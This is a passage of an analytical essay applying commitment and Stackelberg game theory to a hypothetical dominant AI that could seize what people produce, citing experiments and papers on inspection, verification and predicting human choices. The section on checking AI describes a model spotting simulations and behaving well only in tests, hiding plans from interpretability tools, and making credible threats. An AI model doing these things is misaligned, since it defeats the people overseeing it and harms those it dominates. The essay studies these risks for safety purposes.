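The strong side has to be bound by its rule, because if the weak side spent 1/8 anyway, the strong side would rather reply with 3/8. As in a commitment race, it also has to announce the rule in time. If the weak side has already spent 1/8 when it hears about the rule, the strong side has to spend 1 and gets only 0.78, and the weak side ends up with a small loss.

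Someone who commits to a reaction rule before the other side has decided anything is a leader again. She now chooses among rules, and a new action only adds to them, so the proof applies.

### When people set the rule

People can also commit to reaction rules. In the running example, committing to a single action doesn't help them, because the AI seizes whether they produce or withhold, and they get at most 1. But they could commit to producing only if the AI commits to complete restraint, which is similar to insisting on payment in advance. The AI then gets 3 if it agrees and at most 2 if it refuses, so it agrees, and people get 2. When the AI led with its half-and-half commitment, it got 3.5 and people got 1.

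The AI can now lose from a new option even though it still chooses among commitments. Suppose it becomes able to pay people as well as leave them alone, and paying gives it 2.2 and people 3 if they produce. People can now insist on being paid. The AI agrees because refusing would give it only 2, and it ends up 0.8 worse off than when it had no way to pay. The proof doesn't apply here because it requires a fixed response rule, and people choose theirs after seeing the AI's menu.

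*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) proves that if each player in a two-player game can make its commitment depend on the other's, their commitments can bring about any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure by itself. The model avoids the circularity that such commitments can create, for example when two players each promise to do whatever the other does.

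In the running example, the AI can secure 2 by seizing and people can secure 1 by withholding. The theorem therefore allows both the AI's favourite result, 3.5 for the AI and 1 for people, and the people's favourite, 3 and 2. Conditional commitments could get both sides out of the bad equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't determine who would get the better terms.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* concerns computer agents that are transparent to each other and so can more easily use commitments of this kind. It notes that bargains can still fail when one side knows something the other doesn't, and proposes letting agents commit to reveal that information if certain conditions are met. This transparency gives AIs dealing with each other an advantage over people, who have no source code to show. People's closest equivalent is probably a public law with automatic penalties.

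### Speed

A dominant AI would presumably react much faster than people do. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that reacting faster can make a player the follower.

They study organisations that score people with a formula, and people who change their behaviour to get better scores. For example, loan applicants may sign up for extra credit cards to improve the score a bank gives them. Earlier research treated the organisation as the leader. But if the organisation updates its formula every few hours and people adapt once a week, it has time to find its best response before people adapt again. People who understand this will act as leaders, choosing their behaviour with that response in mind.

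Some ride-hailing drivers have led this way. They log off together, the pricing algorithm reacts to the apparent shortage by raising fares, and they log back on. It works only if enough of them join in, since a driver who logged off alone would lose rides.

The organisation may even prefer to follow. In one of the paper's models, a lender multiplies each applicant's score by a weight to predict an outcome such as repayment. True scores average zero with a variance of 1, each extra point predicts one extra unit of the outcome, and applicants can inflate their scores by up to 2. If they inflate them by m, the lender's best weight is 1/(1 + m²), so it relies less on the score as inflation increases.

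If the lender fixes its weight first, applicants inflate by the full 2 units, and the lender's best weight is 1/5. The inflation then raises an applicant's prediction by 2 × 1/5, or 0.4. If the applicants lead, inflating by m units gains them m/(1 + m²), which is highest at m = 1. They therefore inflate by only 1 unit, the lender responds with a weight of 1/2, and they gain 0.5. The lender's loss from the inflation (half the average squared error) also falls, from 0.4 to 0.25.

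Zrnic and colleagues also ran simulations of 50,000 rounds, in which the slow side moved once a round and the fast side moved 100 or 200 times. In some settings, both sides did better when people led. In others, such as when people had little room to manipulate their data, the order made no difference in the long run.

These results support the idea that people could lead a faster AI, but in the model the organisation chooses its own speed and can become the leader by updating less often than people do. A fast AI could do the same if it could stop reacting and people believed it would not start again.

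### People against learning algorithms

People have led machines in an experiment. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2008), a working paper later published in a journal, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues had more than 600 people play against learning algorithms in a two-seller version of Stackelberg's market. The price was 109 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. In the equilibrium where both sellers choose simultaneously, each produces 36 units and earns 1,296 a round. If one seller leads, it produces 54 units and earns 1,458, while the follower produces 27 and earns 729.

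Each game lasted 40 rounds. The players knew they were facing a computer, but not which of five learning rules it used. Most played over the internet for a place on a public list of high scores. Others played in a laboratory for money and earned about €10 each.

One algorithm chose the best response to its opponent's output in the previous round, with a little random variation. People quickly learned to exploit it, usually by acting as the leader. If someone keeps producing 54 units, the algorithm produces about 27.

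Some players found even more profitable methods. For example, repeating the quantities 108, 70, 54 and 42 earns −108, 2,660, 1,890 and 1,638, ignoring random variation, for an average of 1,520 per round. The player floods the market in the first round of each cycle, so the algorithm produces nothing in the second, and then profits while the algorithm gradually raises its output again.

People also exploited three of the other algorithms, but not the one that copied whichever player had earned more in the previous round. If someone produces 54 and earns more than this algorithm, it produces 54 as well, and neither makes any profit. On average, it did better than the people who played it. Dürsch and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment and found that people were much more aggressive towards the computers than towards other people. This aggression was profitable against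 the algorithms that gave way, but not against the one that copied.

These algorithms were very simple and didn't try to work out what their opponents were planning, so people were the more sophisticated side. The experiment shows that a player who only adapts can end up as the follower, but not that a less capable player can lead a more capable one. A dominant AI might recognise what people were doing and refuse to go along with it, or pretend to have different preferences.

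### How long people could keep the lead

People can act first, because they build AIs, train them and pass laws about them before any AI is dominant. Training also lets people influence how an AI will respond to their commitments, which most leaders can't do with their followers. If training reliably produced AIs that gave way to those commitments, people would keep the lead for as long as the AIs stayed that way.

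But few human commitments are as final as throwing a steering wheel out of the window. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A law would have been harder to undo than one company's voluntary pledge, but legislatures repeal laws too, and the government in Kydland and Prescott's example ends up building the dams.

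A human commitment can work even if the AI isn't certain it will hold. Suppose people say they will produce only if the AI binds itself to complete restraint, and the AI thinks they will stick to this with probability h. The AI could instead make the half-and-half commitment and hope that they give in. It would get 3.5 if they did and 1.5 if they didn't, an average of 3.5 − 2h. Accepting their terms would give it 3, so it accepts if h is at least 1/4.

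The AI could also make people a more tempting offer. If it commits to restraint with probability 0.9, people get 1.8 by producing and only 1 by sticking to their rule. They are more likely to give in, but the AI has less to gain, since it would get 3.1 instead of 3. If they held firm, it would get 1.1, so it should make this offer only if it is more than 95 per cent sure that they will give in.

These figures suggest that even people with a poor record of keeping their word could have some hold over an AI that needed what they produced. If the AI stopped needing their work, their rule would no longer threaten it. They could make the rule firmer by automating it, so that nobody had the authority to back down. But an automatic penalty would sometimes go off by mistake, and a very capable AI might find a way to disable it.

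The calculation also treats people as a single player. In practice, an AI could offer good terms to whichever company or country gave in first, and the others would then have to decide whether to hold out while a rival got ahead. Anthropic's new policy already makes a pause depend on how close its competitors are.

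## Whether people could see what an AI has committed to

An AI's commitment changes what people do only if they notice it and believe it. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window gains nothing if the other driver is looking at his phone. Those who think a dominant AI would be close to an ideal leader assume it could make people both notice and believe its commitments, while those who think dominance makes promises hard to believe doubt this. Part of this dispute is about the AI's motive to break its word. But even if the AI can't break its word, people still have to find out what it has committed to, and they may get it wrong.

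### An inspector who is sometimes wrong

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's observation of the leader's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first.

To see why, suppose the AI in the running example can commit to restraint or to seizure, but not to a random choice between them. If people see the commitment, the AI chooses restraint and gets 3. Now suppose people instead rely on an inspector whose report is wrong 5 per cent of the time, whichever action the AI has chosen.

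Suppose people are certain that the AI will show restraint, and the inspector reports seizure. They know that inspectors make mistakes, so they conclude that the report is wrong and produce anyway. But then the AI can seize and get 4 whatever the inspector reports, so people were wrong to be certain. If they are certain of seizure instead, they dismiss reports of restraint and withhold. The AI then gets 2 by seizing and 1 by showing restraint, so it seizes, as they expected.

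This is the only pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. The AI gets 2, as it would if nobody could see anything. The result would be the same even if the inspector were wrong only once in a million reports. Bagwell proved that, with noise of this kind, the pure equilibria are exactly those of the game in which both sides choose at the same time. The proof assumes that the follower always has a single best response and that every report is possible after every action.

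Bagwell's result implies that people would ignore an inspector who is nearly always right, which is strange. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) argue in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* that this makes the result a poor guide to real life. In a pure equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader has done, so he learns nothing by looking. Commitment helps the leader only if information about it is worth something to the follower. In real life that information is nearly always worth something, because people are rarely certain what someone else will do.

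In the running example, the reports are worth following unless people are already more than 95 per cent sure of the answer. Let p be the chance people give to restraint before they read the report. The chance of a mistaken report of seizure is 0.05p, and the chance of a correct one is 0.95(1 − p). People should withhold after a report of seizure if the second number is larger, which it is when p is below 0.95. By the same reasoning, they should believe a report of restraint if p is above 0.05.

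Suppose people think there is a 6 per cent chance that the AI always seizes, and a 6 per cent chance that it never does. Whatever they expect from an ordinary AI, p is then between 0.06 and 0.94, so they follow the report. An ordinary AI gets 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1, or 2.9, by showing restraint, and 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 4, or 2.1, by seizing. It therefore shows restraint, and loses only 0.1 to the inspector's mistakes. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer cite a more general result by Maggi (1999), in which commitment regains its value because the leader knows something about herself that the follower doesn't.

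Nobody is likely to be 95 per cent sure what a new and very capable AI wants, so Bagwell's pure equilibrium seems a small worry in practice.

### Seizing often enough to keep people listening

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that Bagwell's result depends on considering only pure strategies, and that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one when the noise is small.

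In the running example, the AI draws its commitment at random, choosing restraint with probability 0.95. People get a report on the result of the draw, unlike in the mixed commitments discussed earlier, where they know the probabilities because the AI has bound itself to them. At p = 0.95, a report of seizure is as likely to be wrong as right. Producing after such a report gives people 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1, the same as withholding. They are therefore willing to randomise. Suppose they produce with probability q after a report of seizure, and always produce after a report of restraint.

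If the AI shows restraint, people produce with probability 0.95 + 0.05q, and the AI gets 2.9 + 0.1q. If it seizes, they produce with probability 0.05 + 0.95q, and it gets 2.1 + 1.9q. The AI is willing to randomise only if these two payoffs are equal, which requires q = 4/9. The AI then gets about 2.94, and people get 1.9. With perfect observation, the AI would get 3 and people would get 2.

The AI has to seize now and then, because people would otherwise stop paying attention to warnings. It gains nothing from these seizures on average, and they become rarer as the inspector improves.

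In a third equilibrium, the AI shows restraint only 5 per cent of the time, people produce after 5/9 of the reports of restraint, and the AI gets about 2.06. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the good equilibrium. However, Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, tried a wide variety of models of learning and evolution on Bagwell's game. Almost all of them could end in the equilibrium where moving first brings no advantage, and many could end nowhere else. The running example suggests that this is because either side loses by changing what it does in the bad equilibrium, whereas in the good one both sides are indifferent between the actions they randomise over and so lose nothing by departing from the required probabilities.

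### Envelopes in a lecture hall

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, a 1998 working paper that appeared in a journal in 2000, Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's claim on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. At 1.60 German marks per unit, the leader's payoffs in their game were exactly the AI's payoffs in the running example. Followers also gained 1.60 marks, or 1 unit, by giving the right reply to either action, as people do in the running example. So the students were in effect playing our game, although the instructions called the actions only "left" and "right".

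The experiment had three versions with 40 students each, half of them leaders. The follower's information was always correct in the first version, wrong 1 per cent of the time in the second, and wrong 10 per cent of the time in the third. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. A numbered chip drawn from an urn of 100 then determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. Followers chose before opening the envelope. Everyone played five rounds, with a new partner each time.

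The table shows how many of the 20 leaders chose the action that corresponds to restraint.

| Follower's information | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| Wrong 1% of the time | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

If Bagwell's pure equilibrium described what people do, the numbers in the bottom two rows would fall towards zero as the students gained experience. They rose instead. In an extra session with 11 pairs, ten rounds and 10 per cent noise, 3 leaders chose restraint in the first round and 9 did so in each of the last three. (The decline in the top row may be due to boredom. Huck and Müller thought the students understood that version after two rounds and started trying other things for a change.)

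The followers mostly believed the report in the envelope. In the noisy versions, they withheld after 16 of 212 reports of restraint, or 7.5 per cent. Followers whose information was always correct withheld after 10.4 per cent of such reports. Leaders learnt that they did better by showing restraint, and more of them chose it.

A leader can rely on such followers even when reports are quite noisy. If reports are wrong with probability e and people always follow them, the AI gets 3 − 2e from restraint and 2 + 2e from seizure, so restraint is better when e is below 1/4.

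This is good evidence that small random errors don't destroy the value of commitment, but weaker evidence about an AI. The students knew exactly how often the reports were wrong, and they could see the truth when they opened the envelope after every round. Most importantly, the chip determined which reports were false, and the leader had no influence over it.

### When looking costs something

Inspections also take time and money. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including Stackelberg's duopoly, if the follower faces even a small cost to see the leader's move, both players get the payoffs they would get if the follower couldn't see it. The reasoning is like Bagwell's. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes.

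That result depends on a continuous range of actions, such as quantities. In the running example, with only two actions, the AI can keep its whole advantage. Suppose looking lowers people's payoff by 0.05. The AI shows restraint with probability 0.95, and people look half the time and produce without looking the other half. Looking saves them 1 unit in the 5 per cent of cases where the AI seizes, which exactly offsets the 0.05. If the AI seizes, it gets 2 when people look and 4 when they don't, an average of 3, the same as it gets from restraint.

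Nobody looks if looking lowers their payoff by more than 0.5, because people can never gain more than that on average from looking. The AI then gets 2. This agrees with an experiment Morgan and Várdy published in 2004. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, the leader in that experiment kept its advantage when observation was cheap and lost it when observation was expensive.

Morgan and Várdy found that in contests, any cost of observing the leader's move removes the leader's advantage. But this result depends on how the follower observes the move. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the follower choose how precise a costly observation to make, and finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

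Most people couldn't afford to examine a dominant AI themselves, so they would have to share the cost. Each would benefit from an inspection that someone else paid for, so there might be too few inspections even if they were well worth the money.

### Promises about probabilities

The commitment that benefits the AI most is to show restraint with a probability of about one half. People can't establish that probability from a report on a single action, so if they can't examine whatever makes the random choice, they have to estimate the probability from the AI's record.

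Suppose the AI shows restraint with probability p, and people who have seen 25 rounds produce if it showed restraint in at least 13 of them. If p is 0.51, the AI will fall short of 13 about 46 per cent of the time, and people will then withhold. Its average payoff is therefore about 2.57, instead of the 3.49 it would get if people knew p. It does best when p is about 0.7, which gives it an average of 3.27. If people have seen only one round, its average payoff is 2 + p, so it does best to show restraint every time.

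Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, call this kind of loss the inferability gap. It is the difference between what a leader would get if the follower knew her strategy and what she gets when he estimates it from her past actions. They prove, under various assumptions about the follower, that after k rounds the gap is at most proportional to 1/√k. Sampling errors usually shrink at this rate, so halving them takes four times as many observations. Even after 10,000 rounds, an AI that shows restraint with probability 0.51 would get about 3.45, slightly less than the 3.49 it would get if the follower knew that probability.

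The gap also depends on how random the leader is. Karabag and colleagues measure this by

ν = √(Σ z(1 − z)),

where z is the probability of each action and the sum covers all her actions. For the half-and-half commitment, ν is about 0.71. For a leader who always does the same thing, it is zero, and the follower knows her strategy after one round. They also ran a study in which people met an autonomous car in a driving simulator. The car did better with less random strategies, although these would have been worse if people had known its strategy from the start.

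Scarce observations can help the leader as well as hurt her. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) gives one example in which she gains because the follower sometimes misjudges her commitment in a way that benefits her, and another in which the ideal mixed commitment becomes completely ineffective.

In the running example, people benefit when the AI has difficulty showing them what it has committed to. An AI that has to convince them with 25 rounds chooses a probability of 0.7, which gives them about 1.39 on average. If it could show them its exact probability, it would choose one half, and they would get 1.

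### Missed seizures and false alarms

Bagwell's inspector sometimes misses a seizure and sometimes reports one that hasn't happened. Suppose instead that he never raises a false alarm but misses seizures with probability f. Then people who expect restraint can't dismiss an alarm as a mistake. Seizing brings the AI 4 if the inspector misses it and 2 if he doesn't, an average of 2 + 2f. This beats the 3 it gets from restraint only if f is above 1/2. So restraint can remain a pure equilibrium when the inspector misses nearly half of all seizures, but a small chance of false alarms is enough to rule it out. Bagwell's proof doesn't apply without false alarms, because it requires that an alarm be possible under restraint too.

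People may still expect seizure. If they do, they will take the inspector's silence to mean that he missed it, and they will withhold.

An inspector who sometimes can't get in, but always sees the truth when he does, also solves that problem. Suppose he gets in with probability v and people know whether he did. The AI gets 1 more by showing restraint than by seizing when he gets in, and 1 more by seizing when he doesn't, whatever people do. So if v is above 1/2, restraint is better for the AI whatever people expect. People can work this out, so they produce even when the inspector is locked out, and the AI gets the full 3.

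Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a similar game with different payoffs, in which the leader's advantage is secure if the follower sees her choice at least three-quarters of the time. They also cite experiments in which leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their choices, roughly as the theory predicts.

This suggests that people trying to verify an AI's commitments would do better with occasional reliable evidence than with frequent ambiguous evidence.

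### What people could check about an AI

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list commitment and trust among seven factors that could cause harm when AI systems interact. They warn that if AIs can't make credible commitments, AIs and people could miss out on deals that would benefit everyone. The research they suggest includes work on transparency, letting agents simulate each other, monitoring that protects privacy, and institutions that support trust.

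An AI is unusual among leaders because people could, in principle, inspect it directly. Its developers could publish its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. But a model may have hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them whether it would ever seize anything. People would also have to know that the published copy is the one running in the data centre, and that nobody will replace it later.

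People could run the published copy in simulated situations and quickly collect 10,000 observations of what it does. But the AI might recognise the simulations and behave well only in them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had to prevent their trained leaders from doing this. More runs wouldn't solve this problem, because the errors would no longer be random. In terms of the missed seizures above, f would be close to 1, and people would learn almost nothing from a perfect record in testing.

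Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. If their methods worked well enough, they could reveal a plan to seize even when the model's behaviour showed no sign of it. But a tool for detecting such plans will probably raise some false alarms, and a model that had learnt how the tool works might be able to hide its plans from it.

People could judge an AI's commitments by its past behavior, without inspecting its internals. An AI that deals with millions of people builds up in a day a record that might take a human ruler decades, although people would have to pool what they know. But the record is most informative about situations like those it covers. An AI that has shown restraint in a million small dealings may never have had the chance to seize everything at once, and people would most want to know what it would do if it had that chance.

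A restriction outside the AI may be easier to verify than one inside it. Suppose farmers keep their grain behind a lock that opens only with their own key. They can examine the lock without understanding the AI's weights. But they also need to know that there is no other door and that the AI can't copy the key, and the more capable the AI is, the harder it is to be sure of either. Similarly, if a third party promises to punish the AI, people must be able to see that the third party is still independent and able to act.

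Random error is therefore a smaller obstacle than Bagwell's result suggests, because people's doubts about the AI give them reason to follow reports, and students in the laboratory followed them anyway. Deception is a larger obstacle, because a dominant AI would probably be better at fooling inspectors than anyone they had dealt with before. The better it was, the less they could trust even its honest signs of restraint. This supports the view that dominance makes promises hard to believe, at least when they depend on what is inside the AI. The problem is smaller if the AI visibly hands over something it would need in order to seize.

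### Which promises to make visible

People may not want to be able to verify every commitment an AI makes, because a tool that lets an AI prove it will keep a promise could also let it prove it will carry out a threat. Alongside their proposals for building trust, Hammond and colleagues suggest research on limiting AIs' power to make commitments, and they list threats, extortion and mistaken commitments among the dangers.

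A promise of partial restraint can leave people worse off than a promise of complete restraint. In the running example, they get 1 under the half-and-half commitment and 2 under complete restraint. They would therefore prefer an inspector who can certify only complete restraint, while the AI would prefer one who can certify the half-and-half odds.

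## Whether an AI could predict how people respond

The half-and-half commitment is the AI's best because it gives people just enough reason to produce. Suppose people will produce only if the probability of restraint is at least 0.55, perhaps because they resent seizure more than the AI realised. They then respond to the half-and-half commitment by withholding, and the AI gets 1.5, less than the 3 it got before it could seize anything. If it had committed to restraint with a probability of 0.55, it would have got 3.45.

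A probability of restraint that is 0.05 too high costs the AI only 0.05, while one that is slightly too low costs it about 2. An AI can therefore do badly by acting on an estimate that is right on average. Let F(p) be the chance that people produce when it commits to restraint with probability p. It gets 4 − p if they produce and 2 − p if they don't, for an average of

2 − p + 2F(p).

Suppose the AI's best estimate of the threshold is 0.5, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it commits to 0.5, people produce half the time and it gets 2.5 on average. It does best by committing to about 0.70, which gives it 3.25 on average. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it does best at about 0.62 and gets 3.36. So a rough estimate is enough to keep much of the advantage, provided the AI knows how rough the estimate is. People also gain from the AI's uncertainty, since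 a commitment to 0.70 gives them 1.4 instead of 1 if the original payoffs are correct.

An AI that misjudges a single payoff can make the wrong commitment. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) uses a game that differs from the running example in one number: people who withhold from an AI that shows restraint get 0 instead of 1. In that game, a restraint probability of 1/3 is enough to make people produce. If an AI in the running example thought it was playing that game, it would commit to 1/3 and expect 3.67, but people would withhold and it would get 1.67.

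The same weakness appears in most games where the leader does best to randomise. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, suppose that the payoffs of a finite game come from a continuous random distribution. They prove that, with probability one, the leader then has a single best commitment, and that if it is a mixed one, the follower has another reply that is equally good for him and worse for her. If he strictly preferred the reply she wanted, she could shift the probabilities a little towards whichever action paid her more, and he would still give the same reply. She can keep doing this until he is on the point of switching. (Games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss are an exception, because there a reply that is equally good for him is equally good for her.)

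Committing to 0.501 instead of 0.5 is enough if people calculate perfectly, but it doesn't help if they misjudge their payoffs by even one per cent.

### Allowing for mistakes

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) works out how a leader should plan for a follower who may not choose his best response. She assumes that, of all the replies that bring him within δ of his best payoff, he will choose the one that is worst for her. She doesn't need to know whether he has miscalculated or misperceived her commitment, or whether she has his payoffs slightly wrong.

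In the running example, people get 2p if they produce and 1 if they withhold. If δ is 0.1, they might withhold whenever 2p is below 1.1, so the AI commits to p = 0.55 and secures 3.45.

How much the leader loses through this caution depends on how strongly she can motivate the follower. Let Δ be the largest number such that, whichever reply she picks, she can make it better for him than every other reply by at least Δ. In the running example Δ is 1, because complete restraint makes producing better by 1 and certain seizure makes withholding better by 1. Gan and colleagues prove that if δ is smaller than Δ and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, caution lowers the leader's payoff by at most δ/Δ.

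Their proof mixes two commitments. It gives weight δ/Δ to the one that most strongly motivates the reply the leader wants, and the remaining weight to the leader's original best commitment. With our numbers, that means one-tenth complete restraint and nine-tenths half-and-half, which comes to 0.55. The AI's payoffs span 3 units, so the theorem limits the loss to at most 0.3, and the actual loss is 0.05.

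If people might accept a payoff more than 1 below their best, even complete restraint by the AI couldn't guarantee that they would produce. The AI's best guarantee would fall abruptly from 3 to 2, which it would get by always seizing.

Robust commitments are also hard to find. The running time of Gan and colleagues' exact method can double with each action added for the follower, and they prove that even closely approximating the best robust commitment is intractable in general. The leader can't always use a simpler plan instead. In one game they construct, the ordinary Stackelberg commitment and the plan that assumes the follower might do anything both fall short of the robust commitment by at least a quarter of the payoff range.

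When there are several followers, the leader in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) plans for the worst equilibrium for her that they might play. The followers may all prefer another equilibrium to the one she likes best, so she has little reason to count on it. A slight change in her commitment can also sharply change the set of equilibria, which matters because in practice she will often have only an approximation of her best commitment.

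If the AI plans for the worst case, it regains some of the protection against being harmed by extra options. The payoff a commitment guarantees depends on the commitment itself and on how far people might stray from their best response. If adding options doesn't change how far people might stray, it can't lower the best payoff the AI can guarantee itself. The AI's actual payoff can still fall, because it may give up a commitment that would have turned out better for a new one with a higher guarantee.

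### Modelling the mistakes

A leader can do better than prepare for the worst if she knows which mistakes people tend to make. The best-known model of this kind is quantal response, in which people usually choose the better option but err more often when the options are close in value. If A and B have expected payoffs of EU(A) and EU(B), someone chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−η[EU(A) − EU(B)])).

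The number η measures how sensitive people are to the difference. When η is zero, they choose at random, and as η grows, their choices approach perfect best responses.

Suppose η is 5 in the running example. Under the half-and-half commitment, producing and withholding are equally good for people, so they produce only half the time, and the AI gets 2.5. It does best by committing to restraint with a probability of about 0.79. People then produce 95 per cent of the time, and the AI gets 3.11. Without the option to seize it would get 2.99, because some people would withhold by mistake even under complete restraint. The option therefore still benefits an AI that knows the model, but it lowers the AI's payoff by almost half a unit if the AI assumes that people never err.

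Later models also limit how far people reason about each other. In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the other player, often at random. A level-1 player assumes the other player is at level 0 and responds to that, and so on. These limits matter less for a follower who can see the leader's commitment, since he doesn't have to guess what she will do.

Pita, Jain and colleagues combine robustness with a different psychological idea, anchoring. People who have seen little of a guard's routine tend to assume that he is equally likely to be anywhere, and they revise this assumption only gradually as they see more. A leader can exploit this tendency. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, a later paper by Pita, John and colleagues, moves back towards robustness as an alternative to modelling human decisions in more detail.

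### Pirates and doors

The 2010 paper tested these ideas on 218 people, who played a total of 2,960 games modelled on security at Los Angeles International Airport. Pirates guarded three of eight doors, and each player chose one door to attack, knowing what both sides would gain or lose there. Depending on the game, players saw 0, 5 or 20 of the pirates' earlier choices, or were told the exact probability that each door was guarded. In the main experiment, players started with $8, won or lost 15 cents per point, and earned $13.09 on average.

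Pita and colleagues compared six methods of placing the guards, with four sets of payoffs. One method used the theoretically optimal plan, from the software the airport was using. Another allowed for players who might choose any door within 2.5 points of their best and who partly assumed that the guards were spread evenly.

With the first set of payoffs, when players knew the exact probabilities, the optimal plan scored −2.19 on average and the plan that allowed for mistakes scored −0.33. Most scores were negative because there were too few guards. The researchers had expected the second plan to do badly once players knew everything, because it assumed that players partly ignored what they had seen. Its success suggests that people may not fully act on a commitment even when they can see it perfectly.

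In the third set of payoffs, where the players' mistakes did less harm, the optimal plan beat every other plan when players knew the exact probabilities. Pita and colleagues later found settings for their own method that did even better, but a leader choosing in advance wouldn't have known to use them. In the fourth set, one side's gain was the other's loss, so the optimal plan already protected against the worst case and robustness alone changed nothing.

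These results are good evidence that a leader can lose a lot by assuming perfect best responses, and that fairly simple corrections can recover much of the loss. They are weaker evidence about serious adversaries or whole populations, because the players in the main experiment were engineering students at one university, who each chose a door for small stakes with all the payoffs listed in front of them.

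Los Angeles airport began using Stackelberg software in August 2007 and the air marshals in October 2009, and Bulinski and colleagues also list systems for fare inspections and patrols against wildlife poachers. These deployments show that agencies could turn the theory into usable schedules, but they don't by themselves show that the software predicted attackers well. Attacks on airports are so rare that several years without one would be likely under either a good schedule or a mediocre one. Poaching should be easier to study, because it happens often and rangers can count snares, but they are more likely to find snares where the software sends them.

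### Predicting choices in games

A more direct test is how well a machine can predict what people will do in games it hasn't seen them play. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 two-player games with two actions per player. They trained a neural network to predict, from the payoffs alone, what share of people would choose each action.

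They then measured other models on a scale where random guessing scores 0 per cent and the network scores 100.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| One step of reasoning, quantal response and dislike of risk | 82% |
| Two steps of reasoning, with errors that depend on the game | 96% |
| The same, with the depth of reasoning also depending on the game | 97% |

A leader who relied on Nash equilibrium would predict these choices badly, whereas a simple behavioural model achieves most of the network's accuracy. The remaining gap arises largely because people err more in some games than in others. Their choices respond less to the payoffs when a game requires more steps of reasoning or harder trade-offs. In a further experiment with 500 new games, people took longer over games that scored higher on the researchers' measure of complexity and felt less sure of their answers,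 although these correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). A leader who wants predictable followers should therefore keep her terms simple, for example by committing to "I will never seize anything" rather than to a lottery.

The network's own accuracy defines 100 per cent on this scale, so the scale doesn't measure how close the network came to perfect prediction. For their 2024 preprint, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues also left out games with no pure Nash equilibrium, such as matching pennies, where each side has a reason to be unpredictable. All the players were in the United States and could win a bonus of at most 50 cents. They met a new opponent in each game and received no feedback, so the results describe how people approach an unfamiliar game before they have learnt anything about the other side.

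Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, covers many more kinds of choice. They further trained a large language model on psychological experiments written out in words. The data include over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, from gambling tasks to moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. Even a critical preprint, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, reports that Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

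Much of the criticism is about whether Centaur thinks as people do. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. For example, it could recall more digits than people can and give reaction times that no human could match, as Science (2025) reported. This difference might not matter in itself to an AI leader, which needs only correct predictions. But the failures would still concern a leader, because they also suggest that Centaur's accuracy may not carry over to tasks unlike those it learnt from.

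A second preprint, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, raises a more serious problem for anyone hoping to use such a model to lead. People in these experiments often make dozens of similar choices in a row, and someone who has picked the left-hand slot machine three times will probably pick it again. A model could score well by using habits like this to predict choices, without capturing what the person is trying to do. Its predictions would then fail when a new commitment changed the payoffs and gave people a reason to break their habits. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports a similar criticism, that Centaur may have been very good at memorising patterns. Centaur's developers had not replied to the magazine when it published the article.

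A dominant AI might predict people's responses better than either system does. Zhu and colleagues' network is tiny, with three layers of 300 artificial neurons, and the extra training that turned a general language model into Centaur covered only psychological experiments. A dominant AI could also draw on records of how people work, spend, vote and protest. These records would help most where the future resembles the past.

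### From averages to a society

For some purposes an AI would need to predict only averages, and in this respect a large population is easier to predict than a single person. If a million people decide independently whether to produce, and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, very nearly 950,000 will produce. The AI can plan around that number without knowing what any particular person will do.

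People in a society are hard to predict because they don't decide independently. They watch each other, argue, join unions and follow leaders. Someone who would tolerate a 40 per cent chance of seizure on her own might stop work because her neighbours have, which might lead others to stop too. Small differences at the start could then determine whether almost everyone produces or almost nobody does. The participants in Zhu and colleagues' experiment couldn't talk to each other, so we can learn little from their choices about how people influence one another.

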